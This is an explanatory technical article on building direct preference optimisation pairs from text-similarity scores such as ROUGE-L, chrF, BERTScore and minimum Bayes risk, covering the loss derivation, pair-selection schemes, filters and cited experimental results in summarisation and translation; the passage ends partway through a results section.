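# Text-similarity scores as preference signals in direct preference optimisation, and why the gains can fail on held-out tests

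## Background: supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of texts that answer the same input. A label marks one text in each pair as better, and training makes that text more probable relative to the other. DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The labels originally came from people, but they can also come from a similarity score, which automatically measures how closely an output resembles a reference answer (an example answer for that input, usually written by a person). Such labels take almost no extra work to produce where reference answers already exist, as they do for much translation and summarisation. A model trained on them often learns to separate better outputs from worse ones but then performs no better, or slightly worse, on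 new inputs. The explanation depends on what each training stage changes and what the usual metrics measure.

### Probability, imitation and comparison

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given an input $x$ and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

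Here $\pi$ is the model and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. For example, an answer of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm of the probability (about −11.2 here), which turns the product into a sum.

A model can generate text from these probabilities by sampling or by greedy decoding. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so one input can yield many different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which amounts to a temperature of zero and gives one answer per input. Building preference pairs from a single model requires sampling, because each pair needs two different answers. Tests often use greedy decoding.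 Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used temperature zero for their final human evaluations after finding that it performed better than higher temperatures. Under greedy decoding, a shift in probabilities changes the text only if it changes which token ranks highest at some step.

SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the example answers become as probable as possible. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

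$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the training examples.

Stiennon and colleagues gave several reasons why the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) objective differs from producing good answers. The loss does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones, so an invented fact may raise it no more than an unexpected synonym. It also rewards the model for assigning probability to every example, including poor ones. During training the model continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own, where small errors can build up. Comparisons add information that examples lack about which of two plausible answers is better. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries, people preferred its output to the human-written reference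 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times the size.

Stiennon and colleagues called both the imitation objective and ROUGE, a score that counts the words and phrases an output shares with a reference answer, "rough proxies" for quality. A proxy is a measurable score used in training in place of the quality people want. ROUGE is also one of the similarity scores that can label DPO pairs, but using it this way brings back a proxy that these researchers had used human comparisons to avoid.

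### From a reward to a loss

After SFT, the older procedure had two further parts. Researchers first trained a separate reward model to predict human preferences, then used reinforcement learning to raise the score it gave to the language model's outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without either part. Their starting point is a trade-off between reward and drift:

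$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that measures how good answer $y$ is. The frozen model $\pi_0$ is an unchanged copy of the SFT model. (Most papers call it the reference model, which is easy to confuse with reference answers.) The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over texts that $\pi$ generates. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

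This problem has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on training from human feedback, goes through the algebra line by line. Dividing by $\beta$ and flipping the sign turns the maximisation into minimising the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is the frozen model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products do not sum to one over all answers, so the derivation divides them by their total, $Z(x)$. The expression then becomes a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the rescaled denominator, plus a term that $\pi$ cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, and so the best model is

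$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible text. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ in the last term with the model in training gives the implicit reward. It is positive for a text that training has made more probable than it was under the frozen model, and negative for one that has become less probable.

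The last ingredient is a model of how comparisons come about. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the standard one in 1952. It makes the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ depend on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give even odds. Because only the difference counts, the troublesome $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for both answers, cancels. What remains is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one:

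$$m_\theta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

and the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big]$$

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes minimising the DPO loss as ordinary maximum likelihood, which adjusts the parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Training generates no new text. The program reads stored pairs, computes four log-probabilities for each, and updates the model. This simplicity was a major reason the method spread after 2023. Open models still use it, although Lambert now regards DPO as a way to get a solid model but not the best one.

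The DPO loss starts at $\ln 2$, about 0.693, when the frozen model is the model as it stood before DPO began. This is the default in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, according to its documentation. The trained and frozen models are then identical at the first step, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(0) = -\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = \ln 2$. A first reading far from this value suggests a mistake in the set-up.

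If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen output by 2 and lowers that of the rejected output by 3, the margin is 0.5 and the loss on that pair falls to about 0.474. The loss would be the same if the chosen output had fallen by 2 and the rejected one by 7, because it depends only on the gap between the two changes. Researchers call a fall in the chosen output's probability likelihood displacement. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which is one half at the start, shrinks as the margin grows, and exceeds one half when the model has the pair in the wrong order.

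### What beta does

A large $\beta$ keeps the trained model near the frozen one and a small $\beta$ lets it move away. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derived how far. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen output, perfect training multiplies the frozen model's odds of chosen over rejected by

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

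If three in four raters prefer the same response, the factor is 3 when $\beta$ is 1, 9 when $\beta$ is 0.5, and 59,049 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

A similarity score always ranks the same pair the same way, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the factor in the formula is infinite. In that case $\beta$ affects how quickly the model drifts but sets no point at which the drift should end, so where it stops depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps. The same problem arises with a single human vote per pair, though collecting more votes would usually reveal some disagreement.

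Values of $\beta$ do not carry over between versions of the loss. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, searched between 0.001 and 0.5 for standard DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives 5, but for a variant that divides each log-ratio by the length of the output. For a 500-token answer, that is equivalent to 0.01 in standard DPO. The Olmo developers also found that performance rose with more tuning up to an optimum that varied by task, then fell.

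### On-policy and off-policy pairs

The two outputs compared in the loss can come from any source. In the strict sense, data are on-policy when the model being trained generates them during training, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as human writers, other models or an old dataset. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated this difference by changing only the source of the outputs while using the same loss, a close relative of DPO's.

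Common usage is looser and also counts pairs sampled once, in advance, from the SFT model that DPO starts from. *T-pro 2.0* (2025), the report on a Russian-language model, describes a typical recipe. The SFT model generated 16 answers to each instruction, a reward model scored them, and the developers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, collecting 100,000 pairs. Replacing the reward model with a similarity score turns this into a procedure for learning from reference answers. These pairs match the model's own output at the first step of DPO, but less and less as training changes the parameters.

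The source of the preference pairs matters because DPO acts directly only on the texts in them. Pan and colleagues point out that the loss does not explicitly raise the probability of an excellent answer that appears in no pair. Off-policy pairs can contain better answers than the model would write, but they can also use up training on distinctions between texts it would almost never produce.

### Accuracy on pairs and the quality of new text

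Training software reports the average margin and the preference accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen output has the higher implicit reward. Every margin starts at zero, and a pair counts as correct once training has made its margin positive by any amount, so accuracy can be high even when the margins are tiny.

A pair can also count as correct when the chosen output is still less probable than the rejected one. If the frozen model in the earlier example assigns log-probabilities of −60 to the chosen output and −50 to the rejected one, these become −58 and −53 after training. The margin is positive, so the pair counts as correct, but the trained model is still about 148 times as likely to produce the rejected output. Chen and colleagues separately measure how often the chosen output is more probable, which they call ranking accuracy. They consider this more important in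 practice because people sample from the trained model, not from its ratio to the frozen one. When they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO, fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the frozen model had ranked wrongly had changed order at the point of lowest validation loss.

Reports of DPO experiments draw on three measurements, which are easy to confuse:

| Measurement | Inputs | Texts | Result |
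|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy on training pairs | Those used in training | Stored outputs | Share of pairs with a positive margin |
| Preference accuracy on held-out pairs | New to the model | Stored outputs | Share of pairs with a positive margin |
| Test metric | New to the model | Outputs that the finished model writes | Similarity to reference answers, win rate or another measure of quality |

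A win rate is the share of inputs on which a human or machine judge prefers the model's output to a baseline's. Both kinds of preference accuracy measure how well the model classifies existing texts, whereas the test metric depends on the text the model generates.

Preference accuracy on the training pairs can rise while the test metric stalls or falls. The same can happen with accuracy on held-out pairs. He and colleagues trained a model of 7 billion parameters on human preferences about dialogue. As it moved further from the frozen model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but its win rate peaked and then declined. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia experiment, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first and then diverged, with win rate declining while the loss on held-out pairs was still falling. They measured win rate on inputs from the training set, so unfamiliar inputs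 cannot explain the decline. Tang and colleagues found a similar split between training methods: models trained on a fixed dataset classified pairs better than models trained on their own fresh outputs, but wrote worse answers. In all three studies, the labels came from people or from models of people's preferences. Using a similarity score adds another possible source of failure, because the label itself may favour something other than what the test rewards.

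## From similarity score to preference pair

To turn reference answers into preference pairs, a program samples $K$ outputs from the SFT model for each input, scores each one against the reference answer, chooses which outputs to pair, and removes pairs that fail a filter. DPO then trains on the remaining pairs. The size of the scores can determine which pairs are kept, but the DPO loss uses only which output in a pair scored higher. A pair with scores of 0.61 and 0.60 therefore gets the same label as a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.3.

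In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) built translation pairs in much this way, but their score compares the samples with each other instead of with a reference answer. They sampled 8, 16 or 32 translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.7.

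Drawing more samples widens the gap between the best and worst scores, with diminishing returns. If the scores for one input follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is 1.1 standard deviations for two samples, 2.8 for eight, 3.5 for sixteen and 4.1 for thirty-two. A higher temperature also widens the gap, partly by producing text that the model would almost never write under greedy decoding. Without enough variety, there is little to rank. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, note that responses from a single model are so alike that they are harder to score than responses from many models.

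### Scoring an output against a reference answer

Most similarity scores combine precision, the share of the output that matches the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer that the output covers. ROUGE-L measures the match by the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. For an output $y$ and a reference answer $a$, with lengths counted in words,

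$$P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(y,a)}{|y|}, \qquad R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(y,a)}{|a|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(y,a)}{|y|+|a|}$$

chrF counts matching sequences of characters, so "avoid" and "avoided" earn partial credit. It computes precision and recall separately for each sequence length, averages each of them over the lengths, and combines the averages:

$$\mathrm{chrF} = (1+b^2)\,\frac{P\,R}{b^2 P + R}$$

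The weight $b$, which papers write as $\beta$, is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a help page for translation software, gives the usual defaults: sequences of up to six characters, case-sensitive matching, and a weight of 2. That weight favours recall: an output with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.71, and one with the two figures swapped scores 0.54, whereas $F_1$ gives both 0.62. Since adding text can raise recall but never lower it, chrF tends to give a higher score to an output that is too long than to one that is too short.

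Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matches with a comparison of vectors. A neural network such as BERT turns every token into a vector that depends on the words around it. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are, with 1 for vectors that point the same way. BERTScore finds the most similar token in the other text for each token and averages the results. With all vectors scaled to length one,

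$$R = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{a_i \in a}\max_{y_j \in y}\mathbf{a}_i^\top\mathbf{y}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j \in y}\max_{a_i \in a}\mathbf{a}_i^\top\mathbf{y}_j$$

and $F_1$ combines them as before. The raw scores occupy a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version. It subtracts the average score of randomly paired sentences and divides by one minus that average. Rescaling never changes which of two outputs scores higher, and so it leaves DPO's labels alone, but it does change the meaning of a minimum gap. If random pairs average 0.85, a raw gap of 0.03 becomes 0.2.

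A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole text. The score is the cosine between the vector of the output and the vector of the reference answer:

$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_y,\mathbf{e}_a) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_y^\top\mathbf{e}_a}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_y\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_a\rVert}$$

BLEU, long the standard score in translation, measures the share of an output's word sequences, usually one to four words long, that also appear in the reference, and penalises short outputs. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and COMET also takes the source text as input. BLEU suits whole test sets better than single outputs because it takes a geometric mean of the precision at each sequence length, so a short sentence without a matching four-word sequence scores zero unless the program uses smoothing.

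### An example in which the wrong answer wins

Suppose the reference answer is "The patient should not take ibuprofen with warfarin." Candidate A drops the word "not" and reads "The patient should take ibuprofen with warfarin." Candidate B correctly paraphrases the reference as "Ibuprofen must be avoided while on warfarin."

All seven words of A occur in the reference answer in the same order. The reference has eight words, so ROUGE-L gives A a score of $2 \times 7/(7+8) = 14/15$, or 0.93. B also has seven words, but the longest sequence of words it shares in order with the reference is "ibuprofen … warfarin", so it scores $4/15$, or 0.27. A, the dangerous advice, therefore becomes the chosen output, and B, the safe advice, becomes the rejected one. DPO then trains the model to make A more probable relative to B. chrF, with the default settings and spaces ignored, also ranks A above B, with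 scores of 0.88 and 0.35.

BERTScore should narrow the gap, because it gives credit for paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". But BERTScore's formula is still unlikely to score B above A in the ibuprofen case. Every word of A appears in the reference answer, and "not" is the only reference word missing from A. If the seven shared words match at 0.97 and the best match for "not" is 0.75 (both figures are invented), A scores 0.96. To beat that, B's words, including "be" and "avoided", would have to match almost perfectly on average. Omitting "not" also changes the vectors of the words near it, but the change would have to be large to reverse the ranking.

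An optional refinement of BERTScore could make things worse. It weights each token by the logarithm of its rarity in the set of reference answers, on the grounds that rare words are more informative. If "not" occurs in one reference answer in five and "warfarin" in one in 500, "not" gets about a quarter of the weight of "warfarin".

Numbers raise the same difficulty. Against the reference "Take 5 mg twice daily", the wrong dose "Take 50 mg twice daily" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.8, while the correct paraphrase "Take 5 mg two times a day" gets 0.5. Comparing word vectors also helps only a little, because different doses appear in similar contexts. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning, and found it more robust than the other scores they tried. But PAWS relies largely on rearranged words, so this is weak evidence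 that BERTScore would catch a dropped "not" or a changed dose.

The damage from such errors depends on the SFT model's samples. A pair can reward omitting the negation only if at least one sample omits it. If one of eight samples does and the rest are paraphrases, that sample is likely to score highest. Choosing the highest-scoring output also tends to select the one that the score overrates most, and this gets worse as $K$ grows.

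### Minimum Bayes risk scoring

Some inputs have no reference answer. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) scoring uses the other samples in its place and rates each output by its average similarity to them. Yang and colleagues define it as the negative of an average loss, which amounts to

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y' \in H} u(y', y)$$

where $H$ is the set of samples for one input and $u$ is a similarity score. The idea comes from decision theory. If the model's own distribution is the best available guide to what a good answer looks like, the output with the highest expected similarity to a draw from that distribution is the safest choice. In its original use, MBR decoding, a system generates many translations for every input and returns the one with the highest $S$. This improves translation but is slow, and Yang and colleagues wanted to train a model that would do as well in a single pass. They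 used BLEURT for $u$ and needed only source sentences, not their translations.

Scoring takes more work than it does with a reference answer. Thirty-two samples require 992 comparisons between different outputs instead of 32.

The ibuprofen example shows what MBR does and does not repair. Suppose the model produces four samples, and ROUGE-L compares each with the other three:

| Sample | Average similarity to the others |
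|---|---|
| The patient should not take ibuprofen with warfarin. | 0.69 |
| The patient should take ibuprofen with warfarin. | 0.67 |
| The patient must not take ibuprofen with warfarin. | 0.65 |
| Ibuprofen must be avoided while on warfarin. | 0.27 |

A correct sentence now comes first, but the dangerous one still outranks a correct sentence that uses "must" for "should". The paraphrase comes last because its wording is unusual, though it would probably do better under a learned score such as BLEURT. Whatever the choice of $u$, MBR favours consensus, so if most samples share a mistake, the mistake raises their scores. Yang and colleagues warn that the method could amplify undesirable language when similar translations agree on it.

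### Choosing which outputs to pair

Ranking $K$ outputs gives up to $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of selecting from them. They trained BLOOMZ on the selected pairs and measured the BLEURT score of its English translations of a Chinese news test set. The model had scored 59.6 before DPO.

| Pairs | Number of pairs from 8 samples | Score with 8 samples | With 16 | With 32 |
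|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 1 | 63.3 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Best against middle, middle against worst | 2 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| Each output against the next in rank | 7 | 62.5 | 62.4 | 60.4 |
| Outputs several ranks apart | 3 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Every scheme improved on the original model, at least by the measure used to rank the training data. Pairing neighbours supplied the most pairs but did worst with 16 and 32 samples. With 32 samples, it lost most of the improvement.

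The form of the loss suggests one reason. Let $\hat r_k$ be the implicit reward of the output in rank $k$. The margins of neighbouring pairs add up to the margin between the best output and the worst:

$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)+(\hat r_2-\hat r_3)+\dots+(\hat r_{K-1}-\hat r_K)=\hat r_1-\hat r_K$$

At the first training step all pairs have equal weight, so the pushes on the intermediate outputs cancel and the neighbouring pairs move the model in the same direction as the single best–worst pair. This may explain why adding the middle output made so little difference. The schemes diverge later, because giving each of 31 neighbouring pairs a margin of 0.5 requires a margin of 15.5 between the best and worst outputs, which takes the model much further from the frozen one. The model must also fit 31 fine distinctions, many of which are probably noise in the score.

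Another scheme uses the reference answer as the chosen output and a sample from the model as the rejected one. It needs no similarity score, since the reference answer would always score highest, and the chosen text is always as good as the dataset. But the chosen text is then off-policy, and its style differs from the model's. DPO can lower its loss by favouring the reference answers' typical length or opening phrase, without making the model better at distinguishing good samples from poor ones. SFT has usually trained the model on the same reference answers already.

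Similarity bands restrict both scores to fixed ranges. The chosen output might have to score between 0.6 and 0.8, and the rejected one between 0.3 and 0.5. The 0.8 limit excludes near-copies of the reference answer, and the 0.3 limit excludes broken or irrelevant text that the model hardly needs to learn to avoid. One experiment on sonnets used chrF bands to select pairs. Typical scores vary between inputs, so a fixed band can exclude whole types of input. Samples for a short factual question may range from 0 to 1, while samples for a long summary may all fall between 0.2 and 0.35. Basing the limits on the spread of scores for each input avoids this problem.

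Length needs a separate control because, if the score favours longer outputs, the model can learn to write more instead of writing better. A simple remedy is to keep only pairs of similar length, or to balance the dataset so that the longer output wins about half the time. Capping length does less, because the longer output can still win most pairs under the cap. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, discarded responses longer than 1,024 tokens when they trained a reward model, but they did so to keep training stable.

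### Pairs with a small gap

The most common filter requires a minimum gap between the two scores, because a small difference may be an accident of the score, while the DPO loss treats it as certain. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested the effect of the gap using UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which language models rated the answers. They divided the pairs into three groups by the difference in rating, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on each set with DPO. Win rates fell steadily as the gaps shrank. Training on the small-gap pairs also reduced the loss more slowly and separated the outputs less. Small gaps are common in UltraFeedback, where about half of the pairs differed by less than one rating point.

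Pang and colleagues nevertheless argue against discarding these pairs. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest and applies DPO until the gap falls below a threshold. For the remaining pairs, it ignores the rejected output and uses ordinary SFT on the chosen one. With the threshold at 0.5, 7,387 pairs, roughly a tenth of the dataset, were trained with SFT. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to general instructions, MixDPO's length-corrected win rate was 14.4%, against 9.4% for plain DPO. Stopping before the small-gap pairs gave a lower win rate than continuing with SFT.

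MixDPO lost its advantage on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult instructions, where it scored 16.6% with the same model and plain DPO scored 20.4%. Its AlpacaEval score also depended heavily on the threshold. Raising the threshold to 1 cut the score to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5, which sent half of the data to SFT, cut it to 3.8%, almost exactly where the model had started. The results support leaving the pairs with the smallest gaps out of the DPO loss, but they give much weaker support for any particular use of those pairs.

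The ratings in these experiments were judgements of quality, so a small gap meant that a judge found two answers about equally good. Two answers with similar ROUGE-L scores, however, can differ greatly in quality. If an output reproduces a 100-word reference answer but leaves out the word "not", it still scores 0.995. The gap between it and a perfect copy is only 0.005, and any sensible minimum gap would remove the pair. The filter would discard a clear and important difference in meaning, while keeping pairs in which two equally good answers use different words.

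### Two correct answers

Wang and colleagues describe such a case in *The Flip Side of RLHF*. The task was to name the topic of a passage about early colour film. A model gave two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which a reward model scored 7.469 and 7.719. One training method in the study paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, so it treated the second answer as chosen and the first as rejected.

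The method then trained the reward model to widen the gap. Since the answers do not differ in quality, the model could do so only by relying on wording. The same mechanism should apply to a language model trained with DPO, because the loss has the same form. It never reaches zero, and a larger margin always lowers it.

A similarity score could reverse the label and make it look far more certain. If the reference answer were "Color cinematography", ROUGE-L would give that answer 1 and the alternative 0.4 (counting "motion-picture" as one word), and the gap of 0.6 would pass almost any filter.

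Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each response with an estimate of the average reward for that input. Here the estimate was 5.375, so both answers counted as good and the loss did not favour one over the other. Early in training, their method also ignored responses close to the estimate, initially those within about 1.1 points. Average accuracy across six tests of reward models was 76.0% before training. Training on highest–lowest pairs left it at 76.0% or 76.1%, depending on which model supplied the responses, while the full method raised it to 76.7% and 77.3%. These figures suggest that the drawback of highest–lowest pairs was mainly a missed improvement rather than harm, but they do not isolate the effect of equivalent answers.

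A comparable rule for similarity scores would accept every output above some threshold and pair only accepted outputs with rejected ones. This works only if correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. In the ibuprofen example, any threshold low enough to accept B (0.27) also accepts A (0.93). Scoring each output against the closest of several differently worded reference answers would help more.

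### Careful selection against random choice

Some methods choose pairs based on the state of the model instead of the score. Active preference learning selects the pairs from which the model should learn most, to make good use of a limited labelling budget. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with random choice. Both used online DPO, in which the current model keeps generating new outputs during training. The active method first picked the inputs on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The random method drew pairs from the same kind of pool, and the same judge labelled the pairs for both methods.

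The active method did not consistently improve win rates over random selection, whether the judge was a small classifier, a strong reward model or a version of GPT-5. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that samples from a capable model are already varied and relevant enough for a model to learn most of what it can from a random selection. They tested only one active method and no model above 7 billion parameters.

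The clearest benefit of active selection was stability. When Gemma-2B, a small open model, was trained to avoid harmful answers, random selection lowered its average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 or 12.4 percentage points, depending on the judge. The results varied enormously between runs because the model collapsed in some of them. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point. Two stronger base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, showed much smaller differences.

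This finding is compatible with the weakness of neighbouring pairs in Yang and colleagues' comparison, because Oh and colleagues varied which pairs a judge would label, not how far apart the two outputs ranked. Scoring every sample by similarity takes little compute, so the labelling budget hardly matters and the main reason for active selection disappears. Random pairs are still a useful baseline for any elaborate filter. With eight samples and normally distributed scores, the average gap in a random pair is only 40% of the average gap between best and worst. A filter that favours wide gaps should therefore beat random choice for that reason alone, and such a win is not enough to show that the filter has any other benefit.

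### When the model's own samples help

All these schemes take at least one output from the SFT model. Whether that is a good idea depends on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models with DPO on either their own samples or existing UltraFeedback answers to the same prompts. PairRM, a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, labelled both kinds of pair by the same standard. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Its last column shows how often PairRM preferred a model's own sample to an existing answer before training.

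| Model | Before DPO | After existing answers | After own samples | Own samples preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 22% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own samples as from the existing answers. The other four models did better with the existing answers, and their own samples made three of them worse. Sun and colleagues explain the difference by describing two stages in a model's development. A weak model rarely produces a good answer, so ranking its samples teaches it little about good answers, and it benefits from varied text by others. Once it can write good answers, it gains more from comparisons between high-quality texts.

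Results from training Zephyr for a second round support this account. After a first round on existing answers, a second round added 12.5 points when it used Zephyr's own samples and 3.0 when it used more existing answers. Samples from Llama-3, which were better than the existing answers but less varied, added 5.4 points to the original Zephyr and 8.6 to the version that had completed the first round. The order of the data therefore matters. Zephyr reached 33.3% after training on existing answers and then on its own samples, but only 19.2% after two rounds on its own samples.

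The last column of the table shows the test Sun and colleagues propose for choosing between the two sources. They recommend training on the existing answers if the preference model favours them more often than the model's own samples. This rule picked the better source for all five models in the first round. After Zephyr had been trained for a round on its own samples, the rule pointed to another such round, but training on existing answers added more (8.5 points against 5.5).

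The test needs to change before it can work with a similarity score. If the existing texts are the reference answers, each scores a perfect 1 and beats any sample that is not an exact copy, however good the model is. A useful version would compare the model's samples with answers from other models, scoring them all against the same reference answer. This would still measure closeness to the reference answer, whereas PairRM estimates what people prefer.

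## What held-out tests have shown

Researchers ranked a model's own outputs by similarity to a reference answer before DPO existed, and their first results on held-out inputs were good. Later results from translation and radiology are more mixed. A gain is most convincing when the test uses a different score from the one used to rank the training pairs, and when the model had already been through SFT on the same task.

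### Summarisation before DPO

In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to summarise news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. For each article, they used ROUGE to pick the best and worst of BART's own candidate summaries. The best averaged 54.0 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, and the worst averaged 33.5. Yet BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, little better than chance. Fine-tuning had taught BART to write summaries but had barely taught it to tell good ones from bad ones.

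They therefore continued training with a loss that compares candidates. If the candidates are numbered from best to worst, each pair with $i<j$ contributes

$$\max\big(0,\; f(y_j)-f(y_i)+(j-i)\lambda\big)$$

where $f(y)$ is the log-probability of a summary, adjusted for its length, and $\lambda$ sets the lead that each candidate should have over the next. Unlike the DPO loss, this one reaches zero once the better candidate is far enough ahead. It also uses no frozen model. To limit drift, Liu and colleagues added the ordinary SFT loss on the reference summary.

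ROUGE-1 on the test set rose from 44.3 to 47.8. It also rose from 47.5 to 49.1 on XSum, a set of BBC articles for which the starting model was PEGASUS, and from 55.8 to 57.8 on New York Times articles. On CNN/DailyMail, the share of best–worst pairs that the model ranked correctly rose to 79.6%, so ranking accuracy and the quality of the generated text improved together.

Liu and colleagues used ROUGE both to rank the candidates and to evaluate the result, which would normally weaken the evidence. But BERTScore also rose, from 27.4 to 32.1, and when they ranked the candidates by BERTScore instead, ROUGE-1 still reached 47.5. The gains therefore did not come only from a quirk of one score, although both scores use the same reference summaries and could share some faults. The training also removed a visible flaw. The phrase "click here", left over from web pages, occurs in 331 of the 11,490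 reference summaries. BART wrote it in 96 test summaries and the newly trained model in none, probably because candidates with the phrase rarely scored well.

The high accuracy applied to pairs about 20 points apart. Across 16 candidates per article, the rank correlation between a model's probabilities and ROUGE-1 rose from 0.05 to only 0.18. The SFT term was also essential, because a model trained on comparisons alone could select good summaries from a list but could no longer write them. Test scores peaked when the comparison loss had 100 times the weight of the SFT loss, and fell by about a point at 1,000 times.

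Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, followed a similar procedure but chose not to rank by the test metric. Their score resembles BERTScore, except that its vectors come from the summarisation model itself and it matches runs of one, two, four and eight tokens. On validation data from four datasets, ranking by this score improved ROUGE by an average of 3.2% relative to the fine-tuned model. Ranking by ROUGE itself improved it by 3.3%, so training on the test metric gave almost no advantage.

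The benefit varied greatly between datasets. These are the test results for their largest model, with 2 billion parameters:

| Dataset | ROUGE-1 after SFT | After training on rankings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 44.3 | 48.0 | +3.7 |
| RedditTIFU (forum posts) | 28.7 | 32.0 | +3.3 |
| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 53.6 | 54.4 | +0.7 |
| XSum (news) | 49.6 | 49.8 | +0.2 |

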